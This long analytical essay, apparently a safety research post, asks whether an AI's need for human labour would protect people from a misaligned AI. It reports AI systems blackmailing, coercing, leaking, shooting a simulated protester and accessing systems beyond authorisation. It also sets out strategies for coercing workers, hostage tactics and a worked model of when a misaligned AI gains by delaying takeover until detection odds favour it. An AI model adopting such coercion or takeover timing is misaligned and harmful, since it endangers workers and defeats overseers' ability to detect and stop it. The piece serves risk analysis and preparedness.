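The last row shows how an AI with smaller reserves could still win. Suppose it cuts off only the town where a power-plant crew lives. If the crew refuses to give in, their families suffer all the harm, while the whole country benefits. Everyone else would have to accept a blackout to help them, and many might prefer that the crew gave in. The AI could then do the same to the next town.

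People who could disconnect a single data center could threaten the AI in return. But an AI with copies at 100 equal sites would lose only 1% of its computing power, while a family could lose its only home. The supply of new chips would be a better target, because the engineers who service EUV scanners could stop it with little immediate harm to anyone else. However, the AI's existing GPUs could run for years, and the engineers would need food during that time.

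Threats can also disrupt the work they are meant to secure. Schelling notes that during the bombing of London in 1940, Churchill worried that fear would make people late for work or keep them from going at all. An AI that terrorized a city to get its power station repaired might cause the repair crew to flee.

Bargaining can also fail. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents negotiated meeting times with other AI agents. Agents told to use coercion got their preferred time in 53.5% of runs, but 44.7% of runs ended without a meeting, which was worse for both sides. One target model often offered a compromise that the coercing agent turned down. People trying to protect their families may react differently from AI agents scheduling a meeting, but an AI that depends on human labor would run the same risk of demanding too much and getting no work.

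### Threatening everyone at once

An AI that needs the power grid to survive would have trouble using its most frightening threat, which is to destroy the grid. Suppose it threatens to do this unless people build a new data center, which it values far less than its own survival. If people refuse, carrying out the threat would destroy the AI and gain it nothing. People who understand this can refuse, expecting it to back down.

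An AI that didn't care about surviving could make the threat more believably, and a dependent AI might pretend not to care. It might also set up an automatic system that it couldn't call off, but people would have to know about the system and believe that it worked. Or it could threaten to do something that would risk disaster without making it certain. With the values above, taking more than a 5% risk of its own destruction would leave the AI worse off on average, even if doing so were certain to get it the data center.

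Limited threats avoid most of this problem. The AI might lose 1 by cutting off one town, a loss it could bear, and carrying out the threat would make the next one more believable. Hostages work in a similar way. Schelling recounts that Genghis Khan first killed the people he defeated, then learned to march captives ahead of his army, so that anyone who resisted would kill their own relatives first. Captives were more useful to him alive than dead, and the same would be true of technicians for an AI.

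A successful threat may cause almost no damage. Schelling's example is Denmark, which came through the Second World War virtually unharmed by European standards, even though the threat of violence made the Danes submit. An AI that successfully coerced people could likewise leave its supply chain largely undamaged.

### AI models that resorted to blackmail

Researchers have tested whether AI models will make threats, mostly by giving them a chance to blackmail someone. In 2025, Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where they could read internal emails and send messages without approval. A model learned from the emails that a manager planned to replace it and was having an affair. According to Heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, the model could accept being replaced or threaten to reveal the affair.

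Most models chose blackmail most of the time. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Heise reports 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a more extreme scenario, models could let an executive die by canceling an emergency alert.

These rates depend heavily on the prompt. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 65% of runs of a similar test, but in 11% when the prompt gave it the role of a "principal".

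Newer models mostly do much better. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic's models have not blackmailed anyone in these tests since Claude Haiku 4.5, although the company still considers the problem unsolved. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found no harmful actions in 48 runs with four newer models from three companies. Only 24 of those runs tested for blackmail, and a model that blackmailed 10% of the time would have about an 8% chance of never doing so in 24 runs. The paper also warns that the scenarios are public and calls for harder, less familiar ones.

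Some other models still take harmful actions in such tests. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) gave six publicly downloadable models the chance to blackmail an executive, leak documents or cancel an emergency alert. They then adjusted the models' internal activity to make them trust less of what they read. A strong adjustment brought the rate of harmful actions below 6% in every model except Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B.

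Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the earlier blackmail to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools. When it was placed in a dramatic plot and given an email account, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised people on ethical problems lowered the rate just as much.

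A low score can mislead if the training resembled the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had been trained on similar scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Training a model to have good character doesn't always help. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small model on a set of rules that included avoiding harm. Two of the three trained versions then took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model in this kind of test.

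Models may also detect that they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that this has become more common and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. A model that detects a test might behave better than it would in real use, or worse because nobody will get hurt.

At least one agent has tried coercion outside a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives AI models broad control of a computer. The agent submitted code to a widely used charting library, and when a human maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This was clumsy by Schelling's standards, since he thought the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, and the agent had less left to threaten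 after publishing its attack.

### From willingness to ability

The blackmail tests measure whether a model will make a threat when the scenario supplies everything the model needs. The model doesn't have to find a secret, keep a frightened person quiet for months or check the quality of anyone's work. The demand is also small, since a manager can cancel a shutdown in a moment. Blackmail might therefore help an AI get a password or a signature from one well-placed person, but getting a hundred engineers to run a chip factory would be much harder.

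Smith and colleagues came closer to measuring whether threats work, though again only on other AI systems. They told agents to get an AI reviewer to approve requests that it should reject. Telling them to use coercion raised approvals by 5.7 percentage points, compared with 18.9 for persuasion and 31.2 for deception. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run, and in 64–91% of runs they used a tool that raised the risk of harm to a named person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 95% of the time, which partly explains the small average effect.

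Yet the models that made the most threats were not the most successful, and the reviewer never gave a threat as its reason for approving a request. When it rejected a request after a threat, it usually called the threat coercion and said that it made no difference. People would probably be easier to frighten than an AI reviewer, because they have children and bank accounts that can be threatened.

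*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested force instead of threats by putting models in control of a simulated delivery robot. When a protester blocked the entrance to a warehouse, GPT-5.6 shot him in 21 of 30 runs and went on with the delivery. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. In Schelling's terms, shooting the protester was brute force, which cleared the entrance but would not have persuaded him to work for the AI.

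### Ruling through local collaborators

Small groups have often ruled large populations by getting some of the people to control the rest. Around 1900, roughly 1,000 senior civil servants, nearly all of them British, governed about 300 million people in India with the backing of some 70,000 British soldiers. That is about one British official or soldier for every 4,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, 7,500 people could oversee a workforce of 30 million.

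The ratio is misleading on its own, because far more Indians than Britons served as soldiers, police and clerks. They had reasons to serve other than fear, including salaries, pensions and status. The British therefore depended on them, and in 1857 the most dangerous revolt against British power began among their own Indian troops.

In 1942, there were around 3,000 German police in occupied France, while the French police numbered about 100,000. That July, French police arrested some 13,000 Jews in and around Paris for deportation. In Denmark, the elected government stayed in office under German occupation for more than three years. It resigned in August 1943, after a wave of strikes and sabotage, when Germany demanded harsher measures, including the death penalty for saboteurs.

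An AI could use the police and officials of a government it controlled in a similar way, and most people would get their orders from someone they already obeyed. It could also watch people far more closely than any colonial office could, by reading their messages and tracking their phones.

But Britain and Germany had armies of their own people in the countries they ruled. An AI without robots would need human enforcers from the start and would have to keep them loyal. Collaborators could also expect human rulers to keep needing clerks and taxpayers, while people who thought an AI would soon replace them with machines would have less reason to serve it. A worldwide takeover could give the AI one advantage, because there might be nobody left to rescue the people it ruled, whereas the French and the Danes could hope that foreign armies would free them.

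### What forced laborers produced

Forced labor can support industry on a huge scale. By the summer of 1944, more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in Germany, most of them against their will, and they made up about a quarter of the workforce. German assessments put the output of prisoners of war in coal mines at about half that of German workers, and the output of many foreign civilians at 80% or more. Output depended heavily on food, so firms that wanted more work from starving prisoners had to feed them better.

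Open sabotage was fairly rare because the punishment was often death. Deliberately slow and careless work was much more common, and managers had trouble telling it apart from the effects of hunger, exhaustion and lack of training.

The V-2 rocket is a closer comparison with AI hardware because it was among the most complicated machines of its time. Prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp assembled roughly 5,000 of them in underground tunnels. About 60,000 people passed through the camp and its subcamps, and around 20,000 died. The SS hanged some 200 prisoners on charges of sabotage. Many rockets failed, but the new design also had faults, so nobody can say how many failures the prisoners caused. The guards had the same trouble telling sabotage from other faults, and a prisoner could hang for an accidental bad weld. Punishing prisoners for accidents raises *q* in the formula,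 and punishing a whole team for one bad part raises it further.

The Soviet Union got skilled work from arrested engineers by putting them in special prison design offices, with better food than the labor camps and some hope of release. Andrei Tupolev and his fellow prisoners designed the Tu-2, a successful bomber, in one of these offices. So coercion can produce excellent technical work, at least when the prisoners have something to gain and other experts can test the result. Airplane designers are also easier to judge than someone who adjusts one machine among hundreds, because their airplane either flies well or doesn't.

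These cases probably make coercion look easier than it would be for an AI. Most workers in wartime Germany were German, and they supplied the foremen, engineers and guards. An AI that had to coerce nearly everyone would have no such majority to rely on. Germany also seized new workers to replace those who died, which works for people who carry coal but not for the few who understand a particular machine.

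### Which work an AI could compel

An AI can most easily force people to do work that it can check quickly and that many people can do. The ratings in the table are judgments.

| Work in the AI production stack | How an AI could check it | How well threats would work |
|---|---|---|
| Mining, hauling and construction | Weigh the ore, film the site | Fairly well, at some cost in output |
| Replacing servers, cleaning solar panels | Test each one immediately | Fairly well, especially with step-by-step instructions |
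| Repairing power plants and lines | Test most repairs within hours, but at thousands of scattered sites | Unevenly, since one saboteur can black out a region |
| Adjusting chipmaking processes | Wait weeks or months for the finished chips | Poorly |
| Building and servicing EUV scanners | Compare with the work of very few other experts | Poorly, because these workers are so hard to replace |

Carelessness also does far more damage in a fab than in a mine. A miner who works 10% more slowly produces about 10% less ore. An advanced chip goes through more than 1,000 steps, and a serious mistake at any of them can ruin it. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.99% of the time, about 90% of the chips work. If the success rate falls to 99.9%, only about 37% do. That drop takes less than one extra mistake per thousand steps, and the engineers responsible could blame the mistakes on a worn part or a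 bad batch of chemicals.

Fabs already record enormous amounts of data from their machines, and an AI monitoring that data might spot sabotage that a human manager would miss. But it would need to understand the process well enough to know what the engineers should have done. An AI with that understanding would need the engineers' physical labor more than their expertise, and it could direct less skilled people instead.

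AI-directed labor would also make coercion easier, because the AI could check every step as it happened. People who would refuse this work for wages might do it under threat. Today's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography engineers are in a stronger position, because an AI that carried out its threat against them would lose the skills it needed.

An AI would also have little reason to threaten most workers as long as they would work for wages. It could threaten only the few people who controlled something it needed, such as a minister who could order the police to break a strike or a manager who could give it access to a data center. Power plant workers would keep working for their pay and might never learn that anyone had been threatened.

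## Whether people could use the dependence, and whether it will be kept

An AI's need for people protects them only if people can stop working for it or cut off its supplies. Stopping work would take effect slowly, because many servers would keep running for a year or more without technicians or new chips. Cutting the electricity would take effect within days, when the backup generators run out of diesel, or immediately if someone on site also shuts off the generators.

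Many data centers have an emergency switch for cutting the power in a fire, so shutting one down can be physically simple. But to use that switch against a misaligned AI, people first have to notice the problem and agree on what it is. Someone with authority over the site then has to act before the AI spreads to other computers, and people have to accept the disruption from the outage.

### Noticing the problem

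On July 18, 2026, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had instructions to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

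The company's report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes the impact of such cases as minimal. The 81 days are also an upper limit on detection time, because Anthropic may have known about the tip for some time before it contacted the police. Still, this case should have been easy to catch, since the model was working on a task the company had set.

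Another case took longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to an outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents but missed the set containing this one. It discovered the gap in August while preparing transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator.

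Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious. The scale of the search is reassuring about what had already happened, but the search came at least seven months after the January incident. It also relied on Claude to judge Claude's behavior, which works only if the reviewing model is trustworthy.

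Governments have even less information to act on. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, July 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with possibly catastrophic results. The report found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to it or which warning signs are best. Detection relies mainly on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, and few outsiders check the results.

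Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition, common criteria for detection, and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. They also want governments to consider requiring developers to report incidents. A reporting deadline would have shortened the 81 days in Philadelphia, but only if Anthropic already knew about the tip.

### Agreeing on what is happening

People can notice strange behavior without knowing what caused it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Over four sessions, they favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Retaliating against China, for example, would make it harder to ask China to shut down its servers. Four sessions of role-play can't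 show how often real officials would disagree, but they do show that the right response may be unclear even when the attack is obvious.

Agreeing on warning levels in advance might help. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a graded scale. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in products that people are using, and level 3 includes a consistent pattern across several uses. At level 4, incidents are widespread, or there is measurable harm or evidence that the AI is hiding its strategy. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. A government would therefore have to act on the less conclusive evidence of levels 3 and 4, because waiting for level 5 would be too late.

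A scale is useful only if each level leads to some action. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Customers may also object if a company withdraws a popular model on suspicion alone. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT within days of removing it because users protested.

### Authority over the site

Even if everyone agrees to act, someone needs the authority to give the order, and AI companies' published documents leave unclear who has it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines the companies' safety frameworks with methods that engineers use for aircraft and nuclear plants. The frameworks identify someone who can expand a model's use inside the company, but nobody who can reduce it. They also mention authority to pause or restrict a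 model without naming who holds it. Carlucci and colleagues caution that the companies may have assigned these roles privately.

The developer may not own the data centers where its model runs. One company can train a model, a second can run it in rented data centers, and a utility can supply the power. An engineer at the utility could disconnect the site, but she might lose her job for cutting off a paying customer without a legal order. If the sites are in several countries, no single government can order all of them to stop.

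The order also has to cover the right activity. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes training a model from running it. A ban on further training won't stop a dangerous model that already exists, so the authorities have to control the computers that run it. The paper argues that a halt would require several linked technical capabilities, which governments would have to set up beforehand.

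Chinese authorities now classify AI security incidents alongside natural disasters in their general emergency planning, and a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The guide gives officials a procedure to practice, though it doesn't prove that they would act quickly.

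### Acting before the system spreads

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington, based on AI 2027, in which the AI openly went rogue. The players agreed on an international shutdown and unplugged the servers, but doing this properly took a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere, and the players concluded that they had lost.

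The outcome of a game depends heavily on its rules, so this is weak evidence about how fast an AI would spread. But the game illustrates a problem with relying on an AI's dependence on people. A copy on an ordinary computer still needs electricity and somebody to replace broken parts. People provide both for their own reasons, and they can't withhold them from a copy they haven't found without cutting off everybody else.

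Somani and colleagues likewise warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Many participants in RAND's exercise thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once rogue agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario.

The remaining measures would be drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three: shutting down the global internet, deploying specialized AI against the rogue one, and setting off nuclear explosions at high altitude to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse would also disable much of what people need to live.

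### Bearing the cost of the outage

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts possible responses by the damage they would do. The mildest affect at most one data center. More severe responses shut down groups of data centers, parts of the network or robots. The most severe cut power and industrial production, which would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He would reserve these for cases in which people are about to lose control of their future.

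If hospitals, banks and power grids relied on AI, even the milder responses could be disruptive. A hospital that uses AI to read scans can go back to radiologists as long as it still employs enough of them. A bank that lost its AI fraud checks would have to delay payments or let more fraud through. Grid operators can currently plan the next day's supply without AI, but after ten years without practice they might need larger safety margins or have to cut off some customers.

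In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed how far such a failure can spread. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and as a result airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but recovery took days because technicians had to fix many of the machines by hand. The failed software was not AI, and a planned shutdown could be more orderly, but officials could not switch a misaligned AI back on when people complained.

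The cost of an outage affects how sure officials have to be before they act. Let *p* be the probability that an AI will cause a catastrophe if nobody stops it, *L* the harm from that catastrophe, *s* the probability that a shutdown would prevent it, and *C* the harm from the shutdown itself. The shutdown does more good than harm on average if:

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

The table uses invented values, with *L* set at 1,000.

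| Situation | Harm from the shutdown (*C*) | Chance that it works (*s*) | How likely the catastrophe must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early action, little reliance on AI | 10 | 50% | More than 2% |
| Late action, little reliance on AI | 10 | 5% | More than 20% |
| Early action, heavy reliance on AI | 100 | 50% | More than 20% |
| Late action, heavy reliance on AI | 100 | 5% | No probability is high enough |

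In this example, waiting until an AI has spread raises the required certainty as much as a tenfold increase in the harm from an outage would. Real officials would probably demand even more certainty, because voters would blame them for a blackout and might never believe that it prevented a catastrophe.

Preparation can lower *C*. Gruetzemacher recommends more resilient supplies of food, medicine and power, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect it to be survivable. Hospitals and grid operators could also regularly practice working without AI. A hospital with several AI suppliers could switch off one model and keep working with another, though this wouldn't help if officials couldn't tell which models were safe. Many businesses have simpler work to do first. In a Deloitte survey that RAND cites, only one in five companies already using AI had a mature system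 for governing autonomous agents.

### The pressure to automate

Even if people improve all these preparations, AI systems could still stop depending on them, because companies profit from automating the work that AI systems need. Cotra told Lee that the main reward for chipmakers is being able to open more fabs. Utilities also have a reason to automate, since they are short of equipment and skilled crews.

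Data center owners have little to gain from saving wages, but they could gain more from robots that repair servers faster. Suppose a 1-gigawatt site costs $40 billion with its chips and employs 300 technicians at $150,000 a year each. Their pay is $45 million a year, about 0.1% of the cost of the site. If the owner expects to use the site for four years, each year of computing costs $10 billion. Robots that kept 1% more of the site running would save $100 million a year, over twice the technicians' pay.

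In factories, wages matter more. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labor that costs $30 an hour. The robot would have to be as fast and reliable as a person, which BMW's robots are not yet. Once such robots exist, making enough of them could take years, but few factory owners would refuse to buy one that paid for itself within six months.

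Countries have military reasons to automate industry. Binder points out that military power depends on industrial capacity, and a country whose automated industry doubled every year would produce four times as much as a rival two years behind it. Military planners would also want power plants and weapons factories that keep running when their workers flee or die, and these facilities would keep running for a misaligned AI too.

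*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) adds that laws often unintentionally favor machines. Employers have to follow minimum-wage and safety rules for people, and governments tax wages, while AI labor has few equivalent costs. People may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take. If too few young people became line workers or lithography technicians, the shortage would give companies another reason to automate those jobs.

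### Governments that no longer need their people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI planning to take it. They describe two ways people keep governments and economies working for them. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or refusing to buy a product. The other comes from being needed, because companies depend on workers and customers, and governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

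They argue that this need has shaped politics. States that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats their families risks losing their support. If AI did most of the work, paid most of the taxes and ran the security forces, rulers would lose these reasons to listen to their citizens. This could happen even if every AI followed its instructions.

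Binder makes the same point with a comparison to oil states. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. He writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Kulveit and colleagues also use oil states as evidence and add that oil money can buy the loyalty of elites and the military.

The comparison is useful, but oil doesn't determine how a country treats its people. Norway was an established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it remains one. Oil states also show that being needed isn't enough to secure people's rights. Migrant workers make up nearly 90% of Qatar's population and do most of its work, yet they can't vote, and for decades many couldn't leave the country without their employer's permission. The country couldn't function without these workers as a group, but it could easily replace any one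 of them. Workers get more influence from being needed if they can organize, quit and move.

These objections weaken the claim that automation must make governments neglect people, but a government could still be reluctant to shut AI down. If AI supplied 60% of its revenue, a month-long shutdown would cost it 5% of its yearly income. The people asking for the shutdown would have less influence over that government than taxpayers and soldiers have today. Paying citizens a share of AI profits would keep them fed, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also leave them dependent on the state.

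### Keeping people in the data center

Some people have proposed preserving the dependence. One suggestion from an online discussion is to ban robots dexterous enough to do repairs that only people can do now. Its author argues that a ban would also protect jobs and that inspectors could recognize a dexterous robot more easily than a hidden internet connection. But a general ban would prevent robots from doing dangerous or unpleasant work, building cheaper homes or caring for people who have nobody else.

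A milder version in the same discussion would allow repair robots but require an on-site human operator to control them, with at most ten robots per operator. Based on the wage figures above, data centers could likely afford this. The main drawback for owners would be slower repairs, since robots might have to wait for an operator to approve each one.

A rule that covered only data centers would protect people very little if capable robots were common elsewhere. An AI that had taken power wouldn't obey the rule, and it could bring in robots from mines or car factories. The rule would delay the AI only for as long as it took to move and adapt them. It would help more if those robots were scarce or couldn't do the work in data centers.

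Gruetzemacher suggests letting robots do the work while people keep the power to stop them. Robots would need regular authorization from equipment under human control, and their hardware would enforce this. Large power systems would keep physical switches that only people could operate, and restarting the systems would take two people. These measures would preserve most of the benefits of automation. However, a failure in the authorization system could stop robots in hospitals and power plants, and the protection would depend on the people in charge staying independent of the AI. Gruetzemacher concedes that the measures may have limited effect unless countries adopt them widely.

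### Watching for the end of dependence

Other proposals involve watching for signs that AI systems need people less, without limiting automation. An engineer with experience in data center support suggested treating a sealed, fully automated data center as a warning sign if its machines repaired everything inside and made what they needed from discarded electronics. People can watch for such a building because it is visible, unlike an AI's goals.

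The sign would need a precise definition. Microsoft's sealed capsule ran for two years without anyone touching its servers, but nothing inside it could repair or replace them. A data center in which robots swapped failed servers would be a more important step, though it would still need new parts from fabs staffed by people. AI systems might be capable of a takeover years before any site could make its own parts, because a takeover doesn't require independence from human labor. Companies would also build automated sites for profit, so the sign would not be evidence of whether an AI was misaligned.

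A public map of the AI production stack, like the one Cotra wants, would give a fuller picture. Globaia's atlas already covers the stages and their suppliers, but not how many people each stage needs, how long it takes to train a replacement, or how long the stage could run without its workers.

Employment statistics would not be a good substitute. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of economic output that goes to labor, which has stayed around 60% in the United States for over a century. But Binder expects factories might hire more people during an early robot boom. Employment could then rise while AI systems became less dependent on workers.

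To measure dependence itself, a regulator could ask fabs and power companies to run a small section without its usual staff and record when people had to step in. The companies would lose some production and might object to revealing trade secrets. The results would also help anyone who wanted to disrupt the industry, so the regulator could publish totals for each layer and keep site details confidential. Measuring dependence this way would cost much less than banning robots and would give governments time to prepare. But, like the warning levels for loss of control, it would protect people only if someone had decided in advance what to do when dependence fell.

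### If other countries don't follow

Binder objects that a country banning robots would fall behind its neighbors, and the same objection applies to any costly limit on automation. He adds that even if the United States and China agreed on a limit, they would have to stop every other country from developing or importing the robots. Inspectors would also have trouble telling how easily a country could abandon the limit, because factories that use workers only because the law requires it look much like factories that need them.

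Chipmaking is a partial exception because so few suppliers control it. As long as only ASML can make EUV scanners and needs its engineers to do so, AI systems everywhere depend on those engineers for new leading-edge chips. The Netherlands could preserve some of this dependence without a worldwide treaty. But doing so deliberately would give other countries a stronger reason to build their own scanners, and it wouldn't affect chips already in use.

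Monitoring needs less cooperation, because a country can map its own power plants and practice its own shutdown even if no other country does, though it can't switch off copies of an AI abroad. China's emergency planning suggests that countries share some interest in this kind of preparation, but a government that wants an emergency plan may also want as many robots as possible.

Laws that mention loss of control focus on AI developers. Carlucci and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks that assess this risk. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) also cites the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill that would set up government testing of advanced AI. Rules like these could help people notice a misaligned model sooner. Keeping chipmaking dependent on people would be a separate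 industrial policy decision, which lawmakers would have to defend to voters who wanted cheaper goods and generals who wanted more factories.

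## Putting the dependence into a risk estimate

Human labor affects conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe once someone has deployed a misaligned AI, but published estimates rarely quantify its effect separately. In his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that misaligned systems would go on to permanently disempower nearly everyone if they had already caused more than $1 trillion of damage. In a shorter version of the argument, he gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe on that scale, assuming that people can build such powerful systems and that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. Neither figure separates out the effect of needing human labor.

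An AI's need for human workers affects the risk estimate in two ways. It makes an early takeover attempt less likely to succeed, and it gives people time to correct an AI that waits. The estimates below count only takeover as a catastrophe, unless they explicitly include deaths from a failed attempt.

### Acting now or waiting

Suppose an AI wants only to maximize its chance of taking over. Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that an attempt *t* years from now would succeed, and let *d* be the chance each year that people find the AI and correct it. Waiting *t* years is better for the AI than acting now if:

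(1 − *d*)^*t* × *S*(*t*) > *S*(0)

The left-hand side is the chance that nobody stops the AI for *t* years, times its chance of success at the end. The AI picks the *t* that maximizes this product, and the maximum is the conditional risk. *Can the AI afford to wait?* describes a similar trade-off in words, but there the risk of waiting is unwanted changes to the AI's goals rather than detection.

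Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, compares taking over immediately with never doing so. Suppose an AI earns one unit of reward per step, values each later step 1% less than the one before, and faces a 1% chance of shutdown per step. Cooperating forever is worth about 50 units. Taking over is worth 99 units minus the AI's losses from the takeover, so the AI takes over unless those losses exceed about 49 units. Delay never helps this AI, because Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that conditions never change. An AI that will need fewer workers in future has a reason to delay that this model omits.

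### A worked estimate

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A takeover attempt has a 2% chance of success while the AI needs millions of workers, 20% once it needs only thousands, and 60% once it needs none. The last figure is below 100% because an AI that needs no workers could still lose a war. People have a 15% chance each year of finding and correcting a misaligned AI, or about 1.3% a month. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models the risk of catastrophe during rapid AI progress, calculates that a 1% monthly chance of catastrophe adds up to about 11% over a year.

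In the short case, the AI needs only thousands of workers from year 5 and none from year 10, which is close to Cotra's forecast. Its chance of success is 2% if it acts at once, about 9% (0.85^5 × 0.2) if it waits five years, and about 12% (0.85^10 × 0.6) if it waits ten. Its best option is therefore to wait ten years, although people stop it before then about 80% of the time.

In the long case, the AI reaches those points in years 20 and 50, which is closer to Lee's forecast. Its best option is to act at once, which gives it a 2% chance. Waiting 20 years lowers that to less than 1%, and waiting 50 years lowers it to almost zero. The table shows both cases and some variations.

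| Case | Act at once | Wait until it needs thousands | Wait until it needs nobody | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (years 5 and 10), 15% detection a year | 2% | 9% | 12% | 12% |
| Short, 2% detection | 2% | 18% | 49% | 49% |
| Short, 15% detection, immediate success raised to 10% | 10% | 9% | 12% | 12% |
| Long (years 20 and 50), 15% detection a year | 2% | 0.8% | 0.02% | 2% |
| Long, 2% detection | 2% | 13% | 22% | 22% |
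| Long, 15% detection, immediate success raised to 10% | 10% | 0.8% | 0.02% | 10% |

A long dependence protects people much less if they are bad at finding misaligned AI. With a 2% detection rate, the AI in the long case can wait 50 years, and the risk is 22%, nearly twice the risk in the short case with a 15% detection rate.

Recruitment or coercion can also remove most of the protection that dependence provides. If they raise the chance of immediate success to 10%, the risk in the long case rises from 2% to 10%, while the risk in the short case stays at 12%. Forty more years of dependence then lower the risk by only two percentage points. No experiment on persuasion or threats comes close to showing that an AI could recruit on the necessary scale, so the 10% is a guess.

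Paul Christiano's warning of a high risk of takeover within three years implies that an AI's chance of success while people still do the physical work is much higher than 2%. If that chance were 50%, the AI would act immediately in every row of the table, regardless of when robots could replace its workers.

### Which inputs matter most

If the chance of detection is 15% each year, a misaligned AI should wait for its chance of success to rise from 2% to 60% only if the wait is shorter than about 21 years. Changing the date of self-sufficiency therefore doesn't affect the risk as long as the date stays beyond that point. Moving it from year 50 to year 30 in the long case leaves the risk at 2%, while moving it from year 10 to year 8 in the short case raises the risk from 12% to 16%.

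This also means that people who are unsure about the dates should average the risks rather than the dates. Someone who thinks the short and long cases are equally likely would average 12% and 2% to get 7%, if the AI can tell which case it is in. Most of that risk comes from the chance that the dependence ends soon. Averaging the dates instead puts the two thresholds at years 12.5 and 30, and the formula then gives less than 3%.

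The detection rate matters at least as much as the dates. Halving it from 15% to 7.5% raises the risk in the short case to about 28%, roughly the same effect as moving self-sufficiency five years earlier. The rate could halve if people noticed just as many misaligned systems but failed to correct half of them because nobody had the authority to act or the outage would cost too much.

Better detection makes the AI act sooner. In the short case, it acts in year 5 instead of year 10 if the annual chance of detection exceeds about 20%, and immediately if it exceeds about 37%. The risk still falls, because earlier attempts are less likely to succeed. But it never falls below 2%, the chance that an immediate attempt succeeds. Once detection is good, people can reduce the risk further only by making an immediate attempt harder, for instance by protecting computer networks and key officials.

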